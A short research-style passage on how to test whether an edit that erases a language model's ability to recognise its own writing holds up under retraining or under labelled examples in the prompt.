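If an edited model quickly recovers the ability to recognise its own writing, it may have kept the information and relearned how to report it. But it may also have learned to recognise its writing from scratch, which can't be very hard, since a classifier that only counts words can separate AI text from human text. To distinguish these cases, researchers could also train the edited model to recognise another chat model's writing, choosing one whose text a word-counting classifier can identify just as easily. If the edited model needs far fewer examples to learn its own style than the other model's, some of the old ability has probably survived.

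Recovery also means different things depending on which layers the training can change. If it changes only the layers after the edit, recovery means that the edited activations, or positions that the edit missed, still contain usable information. If it changes earlier layers too, they can learn to write the information in a direction that the edit doesn't remove. Recovery would then show that the edit can't withstand further training, but not that the original erasure had failed.

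Putting labelled examples in the prompt is a milder test because it leaves the parameters unchanged. With 16 examples, Laubrock's models became reliably better at telling AI text from human text in 8 of 11 cases on chat messages and in 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. If examples similarly improved an edited model's recognition of its own writing, anyone could reverse the edit's apparent success by changing the prompt.
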